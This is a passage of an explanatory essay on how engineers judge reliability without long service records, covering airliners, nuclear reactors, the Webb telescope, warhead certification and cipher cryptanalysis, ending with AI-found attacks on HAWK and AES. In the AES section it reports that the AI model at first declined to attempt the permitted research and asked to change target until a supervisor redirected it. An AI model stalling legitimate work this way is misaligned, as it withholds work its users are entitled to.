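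The accident therefore suggests that Concorde was more dangerous than a 737, but not by how much, and it is poor evidence that novelty was the reason. Concorde is better evidence for a different part of Downer's argument. Its fatal accident rate was zero until the day of the crash, but nearly 50,000 flights without a fatal accident could support only a claim of fewer than about 60 losses per million. At 1,850 flights a year, the fleet would have needed around 3,000 years without a fatal accident to demonstrate the older 737s' rate. Regulators may or may not have been wrong about Concorde's safety, but its service history was too short to settle the question.

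### How much change counts as change

Airliners have changed a good deal since the Comet. Fly-by-wire controls pass the pilot's commands through computers, and the newest large airliners have wings and fuselages of carbon-fibre composite where older ones had aluminium. Downer argues that manufacturers waited to adopt both technologies until military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both save weight and therefore fuel. Air forces accept far more risk in return for an advantage in combat, so in effect they run a test programme for civil aviation. Manufacturers have also avoided some attractive designs altogether, such as the blended wing and body of the B-2 bomber.

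Downer reports that *Radical Innovation in Scaling Up* (2016), by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation. He replies that this only shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. That reply comes close to protecting his theory from any evidence. If engineers' judgement does not settle whether a change was radical, something else has to, and there is a risk of classifying changes by their outcomes, so that those that went well count as stable and those that went badly count as radical. Downer concedes elsewhere that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification". The 787 shows how hard changes are to classify. Its composite structure was the famous novelty, but the fleet was grounded because of its batteries, which attracted much less attention.

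Manufacturers give innovation much of the credit for safety. Airbus's *Fatal Accidents* cites the new technology in each generation of aircraft, along with continual small improvements, as a key reason for the falling accident rate. Its figures fit this. The fourth generation, Airbus's term for fly-by-wire jets whose computers keep the pilot within safe limits, had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years. The third generation had between 0.12 and 0.14, depending on whether the ten years end in 2024 or 2025.

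Airbus sells fourth-generation aircraft, and the comparison doesn't account for which airlines fly them. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for other airlines, so if better-run airlines also buy newer jets, they account for part of the gap. Still, these caveats probably don't explain all of a threefold difference. The difference need not contradict Downer, because the new electronics mostly help pilots avoid losing control or flying into the ground, whereas his theory is about failures of the aircraft itself. But it does mean that slow change cannot be the whole reason flying became safer, since some of the improvement came from new technology.

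Another objection is that there was never much of a paradox. Downer cites the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, who saw engineering as aiming at usefulness more than truth, and Constant, who observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Engineers can build a good aircraft from a model that is wrong in detail. Downer agrees that this is true of most engineering, but thinks extreme reliability is different. If a system may fail once in 10,000 hours, its designers have to allow for the events likely to occur in that time. If it may fail only once in a billion hours, they must also allow for events 100,000 times rarer, and a small mistake in the model is enough to hide one of them.

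Both sides seem right about different parts of an aircraft. A wing calculation that is off by 3% does little harm, because the wing's spare strength absorbs the error. Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a misfiring MCAS was false, and there was no comparable margin to absorb that error.

### The door plug

In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Nobody died, but the seats beside the hole happened to be empty. The NTSB later confirmed that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

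Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the door-plug failure was stranger than Aloha 243. When a manufacturer is to blame for a modern accident, the cause is nearly always something that tests and models had missed, but the need for the missing bolts was already understood. Downer reads the episode, together with the two MAX crashes, as a sign that Boeing's culture had deteriorated, with managers gaining influence relative to engineers.

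Downer worries less about bolts, which he expects Boeing never to forget again, than about the decisions that no rule can enforce. The company has to keep paying for investigations, admit its own faults, and turn down profitable innovations for reasons it cannot quantify. If it stops, the accident rate may not rise for years, since existing aircraft still benefit from the old habits. Downer admits that a single incident shows little, and missing bolts are only indirect evidence of how Boeing chooses a new material. But they do bear directly on the 737's service history, because half a century of flights with the bolts in place does not show how safe the aircraft is without them.

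## Assurance without a long track record in reactors, spacecraft and warheads

Airliners owe much of their safety to what engineers learned from crashes among thousands of similar aircraft. But the world has only a few hundred power reactors, NASA built one James Webb Space Telescope, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992. The people responsible for these machines judge how far to trust them mostly by testing the parts and calculating the rest.

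### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the waste products in its fuel are still decaying. Without cooling water, the fuel overheats and can melt, which engineers call core damage. Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often this would happen. They list the events that could upset the plant, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and work out what else would have to go wrong before the core overheated. They give each step a probability, multiply the probabilities along each chain, and add the results. The total is the core-damage frequency, usually stated per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year.

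Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. Two diesel generators stand ready to run the cooling pumps, and each fails one time in 50. One more pump, driven by the reactor's own steam, fails one time in ten. This chain leads to core damage at a rate of

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 per year

The inputs can be quite good, because many plants use similar generators and pumps and keep records of their failures. But the multiplication assumes that the two generators fail independently. Now add a flood that comes once in 1,000 years, cuts the grid connection and drowns both generators. Only the steam pump still has to fail:

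1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per year

One chain is 50 times as likely as the other. Analysts include floods, but they can't learn much from a century of records at a site about a flood that comes once in a thousand years. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the backup power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. According to Downer, the plant's safety assessments depended on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about the independence of the backup generators.

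### Estimates and accidents

The first big American assessment, a 1975 study known as WASH-1400, estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The actual record looks worse. Downer cites one count of a serious meltdown in every 3,000 reactor-years and another of between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. The rate depends on what counts as an accident and on whether Fukushima counts once or three times.

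Five core melts in 15,000 reactor-years would give the figure of one in 3,000. The five are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and three reactors at Fukushima. But a single wave caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it is fairer to count three accidents. If the true rate were one in 20,000, three or more accidents would still happen in 15,000 reactor-years about 4% of the time. The record therefore makes the 1975 estimate look optimistic for reactors in general, but doesn't show by how much. WASH-1400 studied only two American plants, and neither has melted down.

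Downer argues that service data cannot demonstrate the reliability that regulators require of reactors, because reactors are too few and too varied. Roughly 400 were operating before Fukushima. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, he says, the record would be too short by an order of magnitude.

Whether that is right depends on the requirement. Running 400 reactors from 1954, when the first nuclear power station opened, until 2011 would give about 23,000 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule from the section on aircraft, an accident-free record of that length supports a claim of about one accident in 7,600 reactor-years. The aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours is one in 114,000 years, and demonstrating it would take a record 15 times as long, as Downer says. But American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000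 reactor-years, and the hypothetical record would be only about a quarter too short to demonstrate that. The designers of some newer reactors calculate a rate below one in a million reactor-years, which 400 reactors would need about 7,500 accident-free years to demonstrate.

The variety among reactors is harder to overcome. They differ in basic type, each type comes in several generations, and builders adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods expected at its site. Downer concludes that regulators can learn relatively little about one plant from another's performance, and that nuclear regulators must actually predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

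The industry has also cited the differences between reactor designs in its own defence. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that the designs of those reactors had little bearing on the safety of plants elsewhere, and formal reliability studies leave the accidents out for this reason. Downer replies that if accidents at other plants are irrelevant, those plants' accident-free years must be irrelevant too.

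The industry has a good case for Chernobyl. The reactor was a Soviet type whose power could rise when it lost cooling water, and it lacked the heavy containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. The case is weaker for Fukushima, whose reactors were of an American design that utilities in the United States also use. WASH-1400 studied two plants, one of which used that design, though it is on a river in Pennsylvania, where a tsunami is not a concern.

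Regulators have a better defence, that an assessment can find a plant's weak points even if its overall estimate of risk is wrong. WASH-1400 had given small leaks and operators' mistakes more weight than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident that designers had mostly prepared for. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Like the steel box around the 787's battery, it limited the damage without anyone having to know how often the accident would happen. Downer wants more planning to limit damage. He points out that operators often put several reactors on one site, where trouble at one can spread to the others, and that American fallout models stopped at 50 miles at the time of Fukushima.

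### One telescope and 344 single points of failure

The James Webb Space Telescope works about a million miles from Earth, too far for astronauts to repair it as they did the Hubble. Engineers folded it to fit inside its rocket, and it had to unfold itself on the way. Webb had 344 single points of failure, which are parts with no backup whose failure would probably end the mission. Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) quotes Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, as saying that a Mars landing has about a third as many.

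Most of the difficulty in deploying the James Webb Space Telescope was in the sunshield, five sheets of thin film the size of a tennis court. Engineers could not fit backups for its release mechanisms into the folded package. According to *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022), 107 pins held the film in place during launch, and each had an actuator that had to release the pin when an electric current melted a small wire. The whole telescope had 178 such actuators.

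Analysts simulated the firing many times, randomly varying the current and the wire's thickness, much as the bridge calibrators had done with trucks and girders. They estimated a 0.9996 chance that the wire would melt. The supplier had claimed a considerably higher figure, but Kalia and colleagues say it was based on neither field nor test data. After one actuator failed in testing in late 2019, the supplier redesigned it. A new analysis, which also covered assembly mistakes that inspectors might miss, put the reliability of each actuator at 0.9994 to 0.9996, depending on the type.

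These are high numbers, but the mission needed all the actuators to work. If they fail independently, the chance that all 178 work is between

0.9994^178 ≈ 0.90 and 0.9996^178 ≈ 0.93

By NASA's cautious figures, the $10 billion telescope had a 7 to 10% chance of at least one actuator failing, not counting other kinds of failure. Every actuator worked. That agrees with the estimate but is weak evidence for it, because actuators that were only 99% reliable would also all have worked about one time in six.

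Engineers could not rehearse the whole mission on the ground either. No NASA vacuum chamber was big enough to reproduce the heat on one side of the open telescope and the cold on the other. According to NASA's *Stress Tests*, engineers tested the telescope in two halves and relied on software to predict how the halves would behave together. The half with the mirrors and instruments spent about 100 days in a freezing chamber in Houston.

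Tests found faults. Loud noise, for example, shook dozens of fasteners off the sunshield. But people also damaged the telescope while preparing and testing it. Someone cleaned the propulsion valves with the wrong solvent, and faulty wiring sent too much voltage into some of the pressure sensors. A review board reported in 2018 that human errors, including the loose fasteners, had added $600 million and 18 months to the project.

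NASA and its main contractor, Northrop Grumman, then drew up a list of checks for every part without a backup, including about 600 inspection points at the launch site. Kalia and colleagues credit this procedure with much of the success. They helped run it, and one launch cannot show what would have happened without it, but their reason for wanting it is convincing. They write that reliability figures are useful for comparing early designs but leave out much of what matters later, such as tight clearances, poor workmanship and causes that disable several parts at once.

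### First landings on Mars

Webb launched on 25 December 2021 and finished unfolding about two weeks later. First attempts to land on Mars have had more mixed results. The Soviet Union's Mars 2 crashed in 1971. Its twin, Mars 3, landed five days later but stopped transmitting within two minutes. The United States succeeded on its first attempt with Viking 1 in 1976. Britain's Beagle 2 never made contact after landing in 2003, and photographs taken from orbit later showed it on the surface, apparently with some solar panels still folded. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli crashed in 2016 after a brief overload in one sensor caused its computer to calculate that it had already reached the ground. China succeeded on its first attempt in 2021.

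Counting Britain and the European agency separately, that is two successes in five first attempts. Both countries that succeeded had already landed on the Moon, but so had the Soviet Union, which had also landed on Venus. Practice elsewhere therefore did not guarantee success. Five attempts over 50 years are also far too few to estimate the next one's chance of success.

All these spacecraft were uncrewed, so the failures lost money and years of work but killed no one. The European Space Agency had built Schiaparelli mainly to practise landing. A space programme can continue with a failure rate that would quickly close an airline, and other programmes can read the report on each crash.

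### Certifying warheads without exploding them

The directors of three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, write to the Secretary of Energy every year to say whether the country's nuclear warheads are still safe and reliable, and whether explosive tests need to resume. Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to help with this assessment. They identify the steps that must go right when a warhead detonates. For each step they compare the margin M, the amount by which they expect performance to exceed the minimum, with U, the uncertainty in both the expected performance and the minimum.

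A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, illustrates this with a detonator. Tests show that it needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. So

M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts

U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts

M/U = 50/15 ≈ 3.3

Even if the system delivers only 140 volts and the detonator needs 105, there are 35 volts to spare. If the ratio were exactly 1, the worst cases would just meet, so it has to exceed 1. The committee said that any step whose ratio is not significantly above 1 needs careful examination.

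This ratio resembles the reliability index for bridges, which also divides a gap by a measure of spread. But the index uses standard deviations, while the detonator example uses limits that the voltages should never cross. If the 10 and the 5 were standard deviations, the formula for β would give 50/√(10² + 5²), or about 4.5. The ratio therefore means little unless everyone knows how U is defined. Congress's audit office recommended that the three laboratories agree on a technical approach (GAO 2006). The National Academies committee later saw some value in their trying different ways of estimating uncertainty, but asked them to agree on common definitions. It also found that the laboratories' list of critical steps and margins was incomplete, and no ratio can be calculated for a step missing from the list.

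Ageing can reduce M and increase U at the same time. If the firing system weakened to 130 volts and the total uncertainty grew to 25, the ratio would fall to 30/25, or 1.2. The main worry in real warheads is plutonium, which slowly damages itself by radioactive decay. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, found gradual changes that do not cast doubt on present performance. The report says updated margins and uncertainties for each type of weapon should be ready by fiscal year 2030, but that statistical analysis of old data is risky when the original tests were not designed to detect ageing.

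### What the old tests supply

Engineers can fire detonators as often as they like but not the nuclear stages, so the margins for those stages come from computer simulations that physicists have adjusted to agree with past explosions. The archive of test data covers more than 1,000 nuclear tests, over 800 of them underground between 1958 and 1992. The laboratories "rely heavily" on it, according to the National Academies (2009). The committee says that when a simulation handles some of the physics badly or leaves it out, comparing the result with test data is the only way to find out how much this matters.

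The archive of past tests is incomplete and contains errors. The laboratories rarely tested a warhead near the point where it would only just work, as the National Academies note, so the minimum that M is measured from depends a good deal on calculation. Records of the earlier tests are also less complete, although those tests are more likely to include the failures and oddities that would be most useful. Some of the designers' notebooks are missing. Scientists who rechecked the old film and instrument traces found mistakes in the recorded data, and Los Alamos and Livermore were getting systematically different estimates of explosive power from the same kind of chemical evidence.

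The tests also limit what the laboratories can certify next. In the 2000s the government considered a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it would have had to certify without a test explosion. The National Academies committee thought this possible in principle if the design was sufficiently "close" to ones that had been tested, and asked the laboratories to look for ways to measure closeness. Airline regulators face the same difficulty in deciding whether a modified aircraft is still similar enough to its predecessors. Existing missile warheads have smaller ratios than the B83 bomb because they were designed to get the most explosive power from the least size and weight. The new design could be heavier for its power, which allowed a much larger ratio. Congress refused to fund the new warhead for 2008.

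Officials still consider the method technically adequate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that the United States has no need to resume explosive testing, though the president could choose to (Salem 2026, *Wright*). A State Department official has defended preparations to resume testing, but his reason was suspected Chinese tests rather than doubts about American warheads, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

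### What takes the place of a long record

In all three fields, engineers could test many of the parts repeatedly before relying on them. The main exception is the nuclear stages of a warhead. Experiments without a nuclear explosion reproduce only a small part of what happens in one, so engineers have to rely on the old nuclear tests for the rest. Engineers could also trust the physics for much of the work, because the heat of decaying fuel and the cold of space follow the same laws in the laboratory and in service. Problems tended to come from outside the calculations, as at Fukushima, where the cause was a tsunami and not an error in nuclear physics, or from human mistakes, such as the choice of solvent for Webb's valves.

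All three fields had earlier experience to draw on. NASA had been building spacecraft for decades before Webb, and the warhead laboratories had exploded nearly identical devices. Reactor designers had the least evidence, because plants vary so much and serious accidents are so few, and their estimates have a worse record than those for spacecraft. Warhead certification has no comparable record to check, because nobody has exploded a warhead since the method was introduced.

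The fields also differ in how bad a failure would be, which matters for the no-retries argument. Losing Webb would have wasted $10 billion and some twenty years, and a warhead that fails to explode does not itself destroy anything. Reactor accidents have done much more harm, but the industry survived them all and could change later designs, for example by not putting all the backup generators underground. Failure on Yudkowsky's critical try would leave nobody to make such a change. Webb also had only one chance to unfold, but if it had failed, astronomers could have asked for another telescope.

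## Ciphers and the record of failed attacks

Unlike a tsunami striking a reactor, people who want to read a secret message search for the weakest part of its cipher. They can study the design for years, try any approach and keep quiet if one works. Makers of ciphers therefore depend more than other engineers on a record of failed attacks.

A cipher uses a secret number, the key, to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into a scrambled one (the ciphertext) and back. Cryptanalysis is the attempt to break a cipher mathematically, for instance by working out the key from plaintexts and their ciphertexts.

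### Why practical ciphers have no proof

One cipher, the one-time pad, does have a complete proof of security. Two people share a list of random numbers, and the sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by the next number on the list. Shifts of 19, 12 and 20 turn YES into RQM, and shifts of 4, 16 and 14 turn NAY into RQM. All lists of shifts are equally likely, so someone who intercepts RQM learns nothing about which word the sender wrote, however much computing power they have. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949.

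But the list must be as long as all the messages put together, and the two people may use each number only once. To send a film secretly, they would first have to exchange a secret list as long as the film.

Practical ciphers use one short key for many messages, so they cannot have a proof like Shannon's. Someone who knows one message and its ciphertext can try every key until one fits. A key of 128 bits (binary digits) has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines that each tried a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. So the cipher is breakable in principle, and calling it secure can only mean that nobody has a method much faster than trying every key.

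To prove a cipher secure, a mathematician would have to rule out every possible method of breaking it, including those nobody has thought of. Checking a guessed key is quick. The P versus NP problem, open since the early 1970s, is whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. If the answer were yes, no cipher with a short key could stay secure as keys and computers grew, so a general proof of security would also prove that the answer is no. Restricting the proof to one particular cipher does not help much, because for the kind of function a cipher computes, the best general techniques can show only that a calculation needs a few times as many steps as it has input bits. Cryptographers would need to show that breaking the cipher takes closer to 2¹²⁸ steps.

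### The competition that produced AES

The cipher most people use today is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects web traffic, Wi-Fi, mobile phone calls and bank cards. It replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. DES keys had only 56 bits, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

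The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the replacement for the Data Encryption Standard in public. It asked for designs in 1997, accepted fifteen candidates the next year, cut them to five in 1999 and picked the winner in October 2000. Every team had to publish its design in full. NIST judged the ciphers partly on how hard it was to tell their output from a random rearrangement of the possible blocks (Mouha, 2021, *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*).

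The teams had good reason to attack one another's work. At the first conference, other cryptographers found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, almost as soon as its designers had presented it. The winner was Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Members of the team behind Twofish, another finalist, published an attack on a version of Rijndael with seven of its ten rounds.

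A round is one pass of a fairly simple scrambling procedure. AES arranges a block of 16 bytes (a byte is eight bits) in a four-by-four square. In each round it replaces every byte according to a fixed table, slides the rows sideways by different amounts, mixes the four bytes of each column together, and combines the result with a piece of the key. If one byte of the message changes, four bytes differ after one round and all sixteen after two. AES runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key.

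### Counting rounds

Nobody can break all ten rounds of the cipher, so cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer. The security margin is the number of rounds beyond those that the best known attack can break. Like a bridge's safety factor, it is extra strength that designers do not expect to need. Engineers can weigh the trucks that cross a bridge, but the load on a cipher is the best attack anyone has found so far, so it may grow as attacks improve but cannot shrink.

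In 2021 NIST reviewed two decades of attempts on AES. Leaving aside attacks that amount to trying nearly every key, Mouha lists these as the ones that get through the most rounds:

| Key length | Rounds in the full cipher | Rounds broken | Work, in encryptions | Message pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10 | 7 | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁹⁷ |
| 192 bits | 12 | 9 | about 2¹⁸² | 2¹¹⁷ |
| 256 bits | 14 | 10 | 2²⁵³ | 2¹¹¹ |

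A message pair is a block of plaintext together with its ciphertext under the secret key. To collect 2⁹⁷ pairs, an attacker would have to get the key's owner to encrypt a trillion blocks a second for five billion years. Attacks that need this much data are called "breaks" only because they take less work than trying every key.

NIST's evaluators wrote in 2000 that cryptanalysts had attacked six or seven of Rijndael's ten rounds, and that the attack on seven needed almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible blocks. Mouha found that seven was still the most rounds attacked as of 2021, although attacks on seven rounds by then needed about two billion times fewer message pairs.

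Two kinds of attack do work against the full cipher. Biclique attacks, which date from 2011, still try every key but share some of the calculation between keys, which cuts the work to about a quarter. This makes AES very slightly weaker than an ideal cipher but makes no difference to its users. Related-key attacks assume that the attacker can get messages encrypted under several secret keys that are mathematically related in a known way. One such attack on all 14 rounds of AES with a 256-bit key takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, fewer than trying every key of the 128-bit version. A system that picks each key at random is safe from related-key attacks, so the security of AES depends partly on how people use it.

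Mouha found no agreement among cryptographers about how large a margin is enough. Mouha thinks a margin of one round would be risky, but that the present three or four should be enough for the foreseeable future, even if attackers break one more. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson has gone further and proposed using fewer rounds to make encryption faster. Cryptographers choose the number of rounds mostly by judgement, whereas the code committees for bridges could at least calculate β for bridges that had stood up well.

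The security margin also protects only against mathematical attacks on the cipher. A program that runs AES can leak its key within minutes through variations in its running time, however many rounds the cipher uses.

### A proof about four rounds

Part of the confidence in AES comes from proof. Daemen and Rijmen designed the cipher so that they could prove a limit on differential cryptanalysis, the most powerful general attack of the 1990s. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference from round to round. If some path of differences is likely enough, it reveals information about the key.

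Sliding rows, mixing columns and adding the key all carry a difference forward in a predictable way. Only the table adds uncertainty. For any given change in a byte going in and any given change coming out, at most 4 of the 256 possible byte values produce that result, so the probability is at most

4/256 = 2⁻⁶

The attacker would therefore like a path on which few bytes differ. The mixing step prevents this. If any byte in a column differs, the number of differing bytes going in plus the number coming out is at least five. Because the sliding step spreads each column's bytes over all four columns, a similar rule holds for whole columns, and over four rounds at least 5 × 5 = 25 differing bytes must pass through the table. Any path through four rounds therefore has a probability of at most

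(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

Only about 2¹²⁷ pairs of blocks have any given difference, so even an attacker who had every block encrypted would have about one chance in eight million of seeing a single pair follow the path.

This theorem is narrow. It treats the pieces of the key used in different rounds as independent random numbers, although AES computes them all from one key. It limits the probability of each single path, but many paths can start and end with the same differences, and their probabilities add up. Most importantly, it covers only this style of attack. Mouha's list includes a method that breaks five rounds of AES with about 2,500 chosen message pairs and two billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can manage in seconds. That method exploits the regular structure of the cipher and does not depend on an unlikely path. So the theorem rules out simple differential attacks after four rounds,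 but five rounds are still very weak. Users of AES rely on the record of failed attacks for assurance that the other five rounds are enough.

### SIKE, or eleven years of the wrong scrutiny

The value of a record of failed attacks depends on who made the attempts, as the case of SIKE showed in 2022. SIKE was a method for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. NIST was looking for replacements for older methods that a large quantum computer (a machine that uses quantum effects to calculate) could break. SIKE's designers relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves, which number theorists had long studied. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the idea in 2011, and the scheme had been in NIST's process since 2017. In July 2022 NIST chose its first winners and kept SIKE as one of four schemes to consider in a fourth round, according to NIST's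 *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key at the lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. The highest level took less than a day. To make the exchange work, SIKE's users had to reveal a little extra information about their hidden maps. Castryck and Decru used that information to find the map, with the help of a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 in a branch of pure mathematics that few cryptographers read.

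People had studied the problem for eleven years, but hardly any of them knew the relevant theorem. That February, the cryptographer Ward Beullens had broken the lowest security level of another candidate, Rainbow, with a weekend's computing on a laptop. Rainbow was a signature scheme from 2005 that had reached the final round.

AES differs from both schemes in how it is likely to fail. Cryptanalysts attack it round by round, so users should see its safety margin shrink before it is gone. SIKE had no rounds by which to measure such progress, and a single paper cut the estimated computing time needed to break it from astronomical to an hour.

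### HAWK

Until 2026, humans made all of these records. On 28 July that year, the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The larger one was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key sign a file so that anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. HAWK's designers relied on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST moved HAWK and eight other schemes into the third round of a new competition for signatures, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

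Experts had already come close to the weakness. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice, called an automorphism, would let an attacker solve a problem of about half the size. Pulles spoke about it at a NIST conference in September 2025, in a talk titled *Hawk: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (Pulles, 2025). But nobody had found a usable symmetry, and HAWK advanced.

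Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how copies of its Mythos model found an attack. They worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as unworkable. Another pursued it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas.

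The work needed to recover a key fell as follows:

| Version of HAWK | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The designers published HAWK-256, a small version not meant for use, as a target for attackers. The saving for this version is a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that an attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Attacks on the two versions meant for real use are still far from practical. Even so, 2¹⁰⁸ was too low for HAWK-512, since NIST wants even its lowest security level to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

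Anthropic wrote that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. Half refers to the size of the lattice problem. Straznickas and Weis showed in their paper on the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, that an attacker needs to solve a standard lattice problem in only about half as many dimensions. The exponents in the table fell by less, between 28% and 41%.

Outsiders could check the result easily, because the released program recovers a key and then signs a message that NIST's own software accepts as genuine. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a research group that follows the field, reported that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had longer than that to consider the attack, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June. NIST now lists the scheme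 as withdrawn. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* quotes Sophie Schmieg, a cryptographer at Google, as saying, "Basically, HAWK is dead." Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the security, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was small and fast.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that he considered the HAWK result very meaningful and was struck that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos had applied existing tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. This is rather uncomfortable for the idea of trust through scrutiny, because it suggests that two years of expert review can leave known tools untried. The third round was meant for following up hints like the one from 2025, and perhaps somebody would have done so before HAWK became a standard,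 but nobody can know.

### Seven rounds of AES again

Mythos's other attack was on seven rounds of AES with a 128-bit key, where progress had been slow since 2000. The best earlier attacks store a huge table of partial results, and one step has to guess among 256 values and look each one up. Mythos found a way to label the entries so that all 256 guesses lead to the same label, which removes the need to guess. Computing the label takes extra work, which Mythos offset with savings elsewhere. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones, depending on how one counts.

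The attack is still far from practical. Green estimates that it would take 2⁸⁹ operations, after someone had obtained the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. He calls the improvement modest and doubts that anyone can tell how real it is, because nobody can run the attack to check. The security margin of AES is still three rounds.

How Mythos reached this result may be more informative than the speed-up. At first the model would not try, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and at one point it asked to change the target. Its human supervisor told it in a handful of short messages to look for something new that was worth publishing, and about three days later it had the main idea. People also tend to avoid famous problems that are widely believed to be hopeless, so the years without progress on seven rounds may be partly due to discouragement.

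Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Anthropic says two of its researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green sees checking as the new bottleneck, since models are even better at producing results that look right than results that are right.

Anthropic also described unfinished work on other ciphers, which outsiders have not yet been able to check. The most dramatic result is on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ message pairs. Anthropic says that Mythos can attack the same 13 rounds with fewer than 2³⁰ pairs, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack doesn't reach LEA's other 11 rounds, but an improvement by a factor of 2⁶⁸ indicates that the published attack was far from the best possible. Serpent, which came second in the AES competition, has 32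 rounds, and Mythos has a practical attack on six. The gains on three other well-known designs were less than tenfold.

Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key schemes, which include SIKE, HAWK and the older methods behind secure web connections. The designer of a cipher like AES can make it as messy as possible, which Green compares to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key, and only a handful of known problems have that structure. Green thinks too few people have studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found, even on the older ones.

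### The disclosure of December 2026

Less than five months later, on 2 December 2026, the NSA, the White House's cyber director and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said jointly that American AI companies had disclosed weaknesses that AI models had found in cryptography in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not name the systems. They judged that the discoveries do not present "an immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA, in its own release the same day, called them a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. Both descriptions can be true of a weakness that is hard to exploit today but will become easier to exploit with better models or computers.

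Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own statement, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. NIST's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, do not share them. The companies also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's late-November papers on lattices, which concern a theoretical quantum attack on the problems behind two of those standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say which systems are affected.

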